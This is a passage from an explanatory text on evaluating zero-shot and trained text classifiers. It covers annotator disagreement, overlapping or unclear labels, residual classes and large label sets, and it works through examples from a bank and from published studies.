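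The main argument for choosing one label is practical, since a message has to go to one team and discussion can expose careless answers. But the label chosen depends on the rule for settling disagreements. Nahum and colleagues combined the answers of three crowd workers in two ways, by majority vote and by a strict rule that labeled a text "inconsistent" if even one worker did. If 40% of people would call a text inconsistent, it gets that label 35% of the time by majority vote but 78% of the time under the strict rule.

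Keeping the distribution avoids presenting an arbitrary choice as the truth. However, it requires several labels for every text and preserves the readers' careless mistakes. The distribution can also differ between groups of readers. The bank's customers might split 60/40 on a message, and its staff 80/20 on the same one.

Whether answers are scored against the majority label or the distribution of readers' labels can change how far a zero-shot classifier seems to lag behind a trained one. Suppose a test has 900 clear messages and 100 on which readers split 60/40 between two labels. Both classifiers get 90% of the clear messages right. On the ambiguous ones, the zero-shot classifier picks the majority label 60 times, while the trained one picks it 90 times because it has learned which way the annotators tend to lean. Scored against majority labels, the zero-shot classifier gets 87% and the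 trained one 90%. If each answer instead earns credit equal to the share of readers who chose it, they get 86.2% and 86.8%, and the highest possible score is 96%.

| Treatment of the ambiguous messages | Zero-shot | Trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, chosen by majority | 87.0% | 90.0% | 3.0 |
| Dropped | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Credit by share of readers | 86.2% | 86.8% | 0.6 |

Settling on one label makes the gap largest, because a classifier then gets no credit for choosing the minority reading. This is reasonable if the bank has a good reason to prefer the majority reading, but if the choice was arbitrary, the 3 points measure how well each classifier guesses the annotators' habits. Dropping the messages hides a problem that will return when customers send similar ones, so a bank that drops them should report how many.

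A distribution of answers can also test the model's probabilities, which accuracy ignores. The usual measure is cross-entropy, in which $q_k$ is again the share of readers and $p_k$ is the model's probability for label $k$:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log_2 p_k$$

Lower scores are better. For the 60/40 message, a model that gives the two labels 0.60 and 0.40 scores 0.97 bits, the lowest possible value, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 scores 2.67. If the bank instead records only the majority label, the first model scores 0.74 bits and the second 0.01, so the second model scores better even though it is more confident than human readers are.

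Models that round their probabilities, such as Jev, can give a label a probability of exactly zero. If even one reader chose that label, the cross-entropy is infinite. The bank could replace zeros with a small number such as 0.005, but the score would then depend on the number chosen.

A useful response to ambiguity is to return every plausible label and ask the customer which one is right, but rounding interferes with this too. Conformal prediction uses labelled messages to set a probability cut-off so that the returned set contains the gold label at a chosen rate, such as about 99% of the time. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* applied it to Jev on CLINC150. Jev's top answer was right 92.6% of the time, but it gave the gold label a probability of zero on 1.8% of the messages used to set the cut-off, more than the 1% the method allowed, so every set contained all the intents. Microsoft-Decision-1,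 a typed model that does not round to two decimals, narrowed 84.9% of the messages to a single intent.

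## Overlapping labels and unstated labelling rules

A classifier can interpret "The machine ate my card" correctly and still be marked wrong if a bank's list of labels includes both "card swallowed by machine" and "cash machine problem", because both labels fit. The choice of gold label may follow a rule that isn't stated in either label's name, or it may follow no rule at all.

### Finding overlapping labels in the errors

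The bank can look for overlap in its confusion matrix. Suppose it finds these counts:

| Gold label | Messages | Predicted "card swallowed by machine" | Predicted "cash machine problem" | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| card swallowed by machine | 100 | 62 | 33 | 5 |
| cash machine problem | 1,000 | 40 | 930 | 30 |

The classifier moves 33% of the swallowed-card messages to the broader label but only 4% of the others to the narrower one, although the counts are similar (33 and 40). This difference in rates is typical when a broad label includes a narrow one, as here, where swallowed cards are a small share of cash machine problems. Similar rates in both directions would suggest that the two labels mean nearly the same thing or that their categories partly overlap.

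One-way confusion can also come from the model predicting "cash machine problem" too often, whatever the text. The bank can check this in the other rows of the matrix. If messages about exchange rates are also labelled "cash machine problem", the label is probably a hub, and redefining swallowed cards won't help much.

The next step is to compare the confusion rates with the similarity of the label texts, for example the cosine between their embeddings. If the classifier often confuses two labels with similar names and definitions, clearer wording may be enough. But the similarity of label texts can be a poor guide to whether the categories overlap. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues found that a classifier put "how do I ask about the weather in chinese" under "weather" instead of "translate", two CLINC150 labels with dissimilar names. Conversely, "men's casual shoes" and "women's casual shoes"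 are almost the same phrase, although few shoes belong to both categories.

The bank therefore has to ask people to read some of the confused messages and list every label that applies. If they often list both, the labels overlap. The gold labels then show whether the annotators chose between them consistently.

The labels "restaurant suggestion" and "travel suggestion" overlap in CLINC150, because a person who asks where to eat in Chicago could reasonably want either. The annotators resolved the overlap with a rule. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues noticed that the gold label is "travel suggestion" when the message refers to a restaurant in a particular city. The classifier they examined, a small model trained on the dataset, had not learned this distinction. A label's definition could include a rule like this in one sentence.

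BANKING77 has a pair of labels with no such obvious rule. Ackerman, Anaby-Tavor and colleagues (2022), in *High-quality Conversational Systems*, trained a chatbot's classifier on that dataset and examined its high-confidence errors. The message "Is there a charge for transfers?" had the label "topup transfer charge", but the classifier chose "transfer fee charged". The researchers couldn't tell what distinguishes the two intents. Since the message doesn't mention topping up an account, most readers would probably choose the classifier's label. The researchers had expanded their test set with messages from a text generator, so this message's label may be wrong. But the original training messages for the two intents were also poorly separated in embedding space.

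Another of their examples looks similar in a confusion matrix but has a different cause. The classifier put "The ATM stole my card!" under "lost or stolen card" instead of "card swallowed", with a confidence of 0.84. A reader who knows both labels could easily choose between them, because the customer says where the card went. The classifier misread the message, apparently by taking "stole" literally.

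### Writing rules for confused pairs

Once the bank knows which labels its model confuses, it can write rules for telling them apart. *From Confusion to Clarity*, whose three researchers work at Amazon, automates this with labelled training texts. Let $c(a \to b)$ be the number of texts with gold label $a$ that the model labels $b$. Each label's confusion partner is the label it is most often confused with, in either direction:

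$$\text{partner}(a) = \arg\max_b \left[c(a \to b) + c(b \to a)\right]$$

For a new text, the system retrieves the 10 labels with the most similar embeddings and adds the partner of each, which gives 18 to 20 candidates on average. It also adds a rule for each frequently confused pair among them.

A language model writes these rules in advance. For each misclassified text, it explains what should have indicated the right label, then condenses the explanations for each pair of labels into one rule. The rule for children's clothes, for example, assigns listings with words like "newborn" to "Infants Wear" and those with an age range such as 2–4 years to "Girls Wear".

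The researchers tested the system with Qwen3-32B on products from the online shop Flipkart, which have 351 labels. The last column combines the two kinds of error in the columns before it:

| Candidates | Right label among them | Wrong choice when it was | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 retrieved labels | 86% | 15.5% | 27% |
| With confusion partners | 98.1% | 21.9% | 23% |
| With partners and rules | 98.1% | 17.1% | 19% |

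Adding partner labels nearly always puts the right label on the candidate list, but it makes the choice harder because the model tends to confuse the new candidates with those already there. Stating the labelling rules removes most of that added difficulty.

Writing the rules as comparisons between labels helps. Rewriting the same knowledge as a separate description of each label raised macro-F1 by only 0.6 points, from 74.2 to 74.8, while rules that named both labels raised it to 76.7. A description of "Infants Wear" has to distinguish it from 350 other labels, but a pairwise rule has to distinguish it from only one.

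The gains were much smaller on the other two datasets, which contain contract clauses (LEDGAR) and abstracts of scientific papers (WOS). These are the macro-F1 scores at the most detailed level of each label set:

| Method | LEDGAR, 100 labels | WOS, 134 labels | Flipkart, 351 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels in the prompt | 57.1 | 56.6 | 65.5 |
| 10 retrieved labels | 54.3 | 53.4 | 66.7 |
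| With confusion partners | 58.3 | 53.6 | 74.2 |
| With partners and rules | 58.9 | 57.7 | 76.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all the labelled texts | 78.1 | 80.4 | 81.7 |

On Flipkart, the full system closed 69% of the gap between listing all the labels and RoBERTa, but it closed only 9% on LEDGAR and 5% on WOS. The 1.1-point gain on WOS was not statistically significant. On LEDGAR and WOS, RoBERTa learned a great deal from the labelled texts that is missing from the generated rules.

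The system also needs many labelled texts. With a tenth of the Flipkart training data, or about three products per label, it scored 70.2, much better than RoBERTa's 31.8 but worse than the 72.3 that Qwen reached with 20 retrieved labels and no labelled texts. The rules also make each prompt about five times as long and double the response time.

When the researchers gave 20% of the training texts random wrong labels, the system's score fell only from 76.7 to 72.1, while RoBERTa's fell from 81.7 to 61.0. Repeated mistakes would probably harm the system more than random ones, because it would turn them into rules.

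### Merging labels or allowing several answers

Rules can't separate two labels that mean the same thing. On Flipkart, the full system still misclassified 737 of 3,880 test products. In 114 of these cases, it chose "Car Interior" instead of "Car Interior & Exterior", which sits in a different branch of the shop's catalogue. The researchers attribute 153 errors to such duplicates. Merging the duplicate labels would raise accuracy from 81.0% to 84.9% without removing any distinction useful to the shop.

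They attribute another 230 errors to labels that really overlap, most of them among Western, ethnic and "fusion" wear. Fusion wear combines Western and ethnic styles by definition. A rule reduced the number of Western clothes misclassified as fusion wear from 112 to 71, but some clothes fit both labels. Merging the three labels would remove 155 errors, but shoppers could no longer browse the three styles separately. Giving a product two labels would be better, since an online shop can show the same tunic in two places.

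A bank or shop that lets its classifier assign several labels also has to change how it tests the classifier. If a product belongs to two categories but the gold data records only one, a correct prediction of the other counts as a false positive. Annotators would have to add the missing labels, at least in the test set. Otherwise the classifier may look worse than one that assigns a single label.

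A bank has less freedom than a shop because a message usually has to go to one team. If messages labelled "card swallowed by machine" and "cash machine problem" go to the same team, the bank can merge the labels. If they go to different teams, someone has to decide which team handles swallowed cards and write that down.

Sometimes the right label depends on a fact that the customer hasn't mentioned. For "Is there a charge for transfers?", the bank could ask whether the customer wants to top up an account or send money to someone. Ackerman and colleagues warn that chatbots often build such questions from the intent names, which may make sense only to experts. A customer asked to choose between "topup transfer charge" and "transfer fee charged" would not know which one applies.

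### Zero-shot classification on 46 published test sets

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* provides the broadest evidence on unstated rules. In it, Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers in published papers with zero-shot Jev. They screened 18,201 papers from four language-technology conferences and chose 24, including 15 that they expected to be hard. For each task, they wrote a question using the paper's own label definitions and its prompt or annotation guidelines. They kept the paper's scoring method and, where possible, its test data. One paper had no comparable test set, and the other 23 provided 46 test sets.

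Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. On the median test set, it reached 86% of the published score. Because the researchers deliberately included hard tasks, we can't infer from the 12 successes how often a zero-shot model would succeed on a typical task.

Jev matched all 8 published methods that had not trained on the paper's labelled data, but only 4 of the 38 that had. This is consistent with models learning from labelled examples the rules that the definitions omit. However, models can also learn the annotators' mistakes or the typical vocabulary of each class from those examples, so the comparison alone doesn't show that unstated rules explain the difference.

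Šuppa and Kopčan then assigned one main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls:

| Main cause | Test sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated annotation convention | 18 | Hateful posts labelled "Incitement to Violence" |
| Large or opaque label space | 4 | Matching reports to 737 hacking techniques |
| Probabilities too coarse | 1 | Building sets of plausible intents on CLINC150 |
| Other or unclear | 11 | Rating how hard medical sentences are to read |

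"Incitement to Violence" is one of six labels in a dataset of hateful posts. The name suggests calls to attack someone, but the annotators also used it for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave the label to 150 test posts and Jev gave it to 85, so Jev found at most 57% of those 150. A model that understood the words "incitement" and "violence" better would not necessarily score higher.

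The total of 18 is less certain than this example. A language model proposed the causes, and one of the researchers checked them and changed 7 of the 34. Because the researcher saw the proposals first, their agreement with the model (a kappa of 0.67) is weak evidence that someone else would assign the same causes. Only 5 of the 18 are rated "high" confidence, and 3 are rated "low", including the test sets based on CLINC150 and BANKING77.

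The categories also overlap. Two of the 18 test sets have more than 300 possible answers, so they could have gone under "large or opaque label space". The table lists only one main cause for each test set, so it doesn't show what share of Jev's errors came from unstated conventions.

Three other typed models scored below the published method on all 17 convention test sets the researchers ran them on. We would expect this if the label definitions lack necessary information, but also if the tasks were difficult for some other reason.

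### What happens when the rules are stated

If missing rules cause errors, adding those rules to the question should reduce the errors. Šuppa and Kopčan could test this because their search for better questions had often produced sentences that state labelling rules. For the hateful posts, such a sentence might say that praise for a hate group counts as incitement. They found 65 of these sentences in 20 sets of optimised questions, added them to the original questions and retested Jev. They also deleted the sentences from the optimised questions to see whether the scores fell.

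| Change | Effect on score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add the conventions to the original questions | +2.5 | +0.9 to +4.4 |
| Delete the conventions from the optimised questions | −1.3 | −2.9 to 0.0 |

Both versions of the original question in the first comparison had calibrated probabilities, so the 2.5-point gain is in addition to any gain from correcting how often Jev picks each class. The search found the sentences using training texts, and these scores are from separate test texts, so the sentences also helped on texts the search had not used.

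The gain was uneven. On the three sets of sentences in EZ-STANCE, the task about writers' positions, it was 9.6, 9.2 and 1.6 points. The unweighted average gain over the other 17 sets was 1.7 points.

On the test data, deleting the sentences that stated the labelling conventions had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.092$), and the effect did not differ significantly from that of deleting the same amount of other text. On the validation data, the deletion lowered scores significantly, by 2.3 points, but the search had used those data to choose the questions, so the test result is more trustworthy.

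The deletion test may underestimate how much the conventions matter. After each deletion, the researchers refitted the logistic regression on Jev's answers to 400 labelled examples, which could restore part of the deleted rule. For example, the regression could learn that posts Jev describes as praising a hate group usually have the gold label "Incitement to Violence". Some of the questions also included labelled examples similar to the text, which could show the convention without stating it.

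Unstated conventions therefore cause some of the errors, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause most of the gap on the 18 test sets. The complete optimised questions added 14.4 points, so stating the conventions reproduced only about a sixth of that gain. The rest of the gain may come from conventions that are hard to put into a sentence, or from asking simpler questions and weighting the answers better.

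Having people label the same texts using only the published definitions could help show whether the definitions or Jev caused the errors. The definitions would be at fault if these readers gave the same "wrong" answers as Jev, and Jev would be at fault if they mostly agreed with the gold labels. Šuppa and Kopčan didn't recruit any readers.

They also couldn't predict from a task's description whether its labels would be clear enough for Jev. Jev matched the published method on some tasks whose definitions cited annotation guidelines, but fell short on many whose definitions didn't. A bank should therefore test Jev on a few hundred labelled messages, even if its label names seem obvious.

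### Residual classes such as "unknown", "neutral" and "none"

A residual class is for texts that don't fit the other classes. Gemini 3 Flash's failure on "Unknown" attacks in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* was typical of the commercial models in that paper:

| Model | F1 on bombings | F1 on "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
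| ConfliBERT, trained | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Confli-mBERT, trained | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The paper describes the first three models as zero-shot, but the prompt printed in its appendix contains five classified examples. None is labelled "Unknown", so the examples may have steered the models towards the specific attack types. The prompt also included a rule to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

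The name "Unknown" can't convey where the human coders drew the line. Suppose a report says only that assailants attacked a police post and killed two officers. This was probably an armed assault, but the report mentions no weapons. One project might accept "armed assault" when the coders are 60% sure, while another might require 90%. We can write the coders' rule as

$$\text{choose the residual class if } \max_k s_k(x) < \theta$$

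where $s_k(x)$ is the strength of the evidence for specific class $k$ and $\theta$ is the amount of evidence the coders require. The word "unknown" is the same whether $\theta$ is 0.6 or 0.9.

Labelled examples can teach a model roughly where $\theta$ lies, but the "Unknown" class remains difficult. ConfliBERT classified 1,717 of the 4,328 "Unknown" attacks in the full test set as armed assaults. $\theta$ may also change over time. Coders labelled 3.8% of the training incidents, all from before 2017, as "Unknown", compared with 11.5% of the later incidents in the test set. Either the reports became vaguer or the coders became more cautious.

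Writing down the threshold doesn't necessarily help. In TB-Dense, the dataset about the order of events in news stories, annotators were supposed to choose "VAGUE" unless they were 80% confident of the order the writer meant. Jev's question included this rule, but Jev scored only 54.4. With a shorter question that described "VAGUE" as the order not being given, and a regression fitted to its answers, Jev scored 62.4. Most of this improvement probably came from adjusting how readily Jev chose each class, since that adjustment alone raised the score to 60.0 with the original question.

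"Neutral" is also a problem because it covers several situations. A person may have a balanced view of a proposal, have no view, or write so unclearly that nobody can tell. Jev also had trouble with the neutral class in EZ-STANCE. The paper uses the label "Neutral", which suggests an opinion in the middle, but the released data uses "NONE", which suggests no opinion.

The meaning of "none of the above" depends on the other labels. If the bank adds a label for forged notes, messages about them no longer belong under "none". An embedding model or cross-encoder that scores each label separately will still give "none" the same score, because its input doesn't include the other labels. For such a model, it is better to leave "none" out of the label set and assign it whenever the highest score falls below a threshold. The bank can set the threshold with a few dozen labelled messages, including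 some that fit no category.

A definition can still describe part of a residual class. Tai and Li's rewritten definition of "Other" helped because that category had typical contents to describe.

### Many labels, close labels and opaque labels

Zero-shot models tend to do worse with more labels. In the study by Šuppa and Kopčan, Jev reached a median of 87% of the published score on tasks with at most ten answers, and 61% on those with a hundred or more. It matched none of the five methods that chose among more than 300. But large label sets also tend to contain more labels that are close in meaning and more whose names reveal little about what belongs in them.

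Labels close in meaning to the right one can affect accuracy more than the total number of labels does. Suppose each unrelated label outscores the right one in 1 in 1,000 messages, and a close label does so in 1 in 5. If these errors are independent, adding the close label lowers accuracy about as much as adding 223 unrelated ones, because $0.999^{223} \approx 0.8$.

A long list of labels does not necessarily make a task hard. Jev chose the correct subject area from 53 arXiv categories for 79.0% of scientific abstracts, compared with 70.2% for the published method, which had trained on only 50 examples per class. On EZ-STANCE, which has only three labels, Jev scored about 20 points below the published method.

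Šuppa and Kopčan took two intent datasets from the same paper, which allows a closer comparison. Jev's macro-F1 was 86.0 with 76 labels from CLINC150 and 71.2 with 39 labels from BANKING77. The second task had about half as many labels, but they were much more similar in meaning.

Classifiers from 2020 had the same difficulty when Casanueva and colleagues trained them on ten examples per intent. Their best model classified 93.3% of CLINC150 (150 intents) correctly, but only 85.2% of BANKING77 (77 intents). It also reached only 85.8% on HWU64, which has 64 intents across 21 subjects. A dataset with many subjects can therefore still be hard, and some of the difference between CLINC150 and BANKING77 may have other causes.

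*From Confusion to Clarity* provides a more direct test by shortening the list of labels for the same texts. In the condition with confusion partners but no rules, the model chose among about 20 labels, and nearly all the removed ones were poor matches. Macro-F1 rose by 1.2 points on LEDGAR (100 labels), fell by 3.0 on WOS (134 labels), and rose by 8.7 on Flipkart (351 labels). Removing unrelated labels therefore made little difference unless the full list was very long. The comparison is imperfect because the shorter lists sometimes left out the right label.

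Opaque category names can make a model inaccurate even when the list is short. When Beskorovainyi replaced category names with arbitrary codes, accuracy was close to chance with only five options. The hacking task has both opaque names and a long list. Jev was given only the names and descriptions of 737 techniques, and its first choice was right for 44% to 55% of reports on three test sets, compared with 73% to 77% for a trained model.

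A bank can separate these effects on its own data. It takes messages whose gold labels it has checked, then offers the model either all 77 labels, the right label with nine random others, or the right label with the nine most similar ones. Results like these would point to different problems:

| Options offered | Close labels | Too many labels | Opaque names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
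| Right label and nine random ones | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| Right label and nine similar ones | 82% | 94% | 81% |

If the bank gets the results in the first column, it should merge the confused labels or write rules for telling them apart. If it gets those in the second, it should use an embedding model to shortlist candidate labels. If it gets those in the third, it needs clearer label names and definitions, because the model does badly even when the alternative labels are unrelated to the message.
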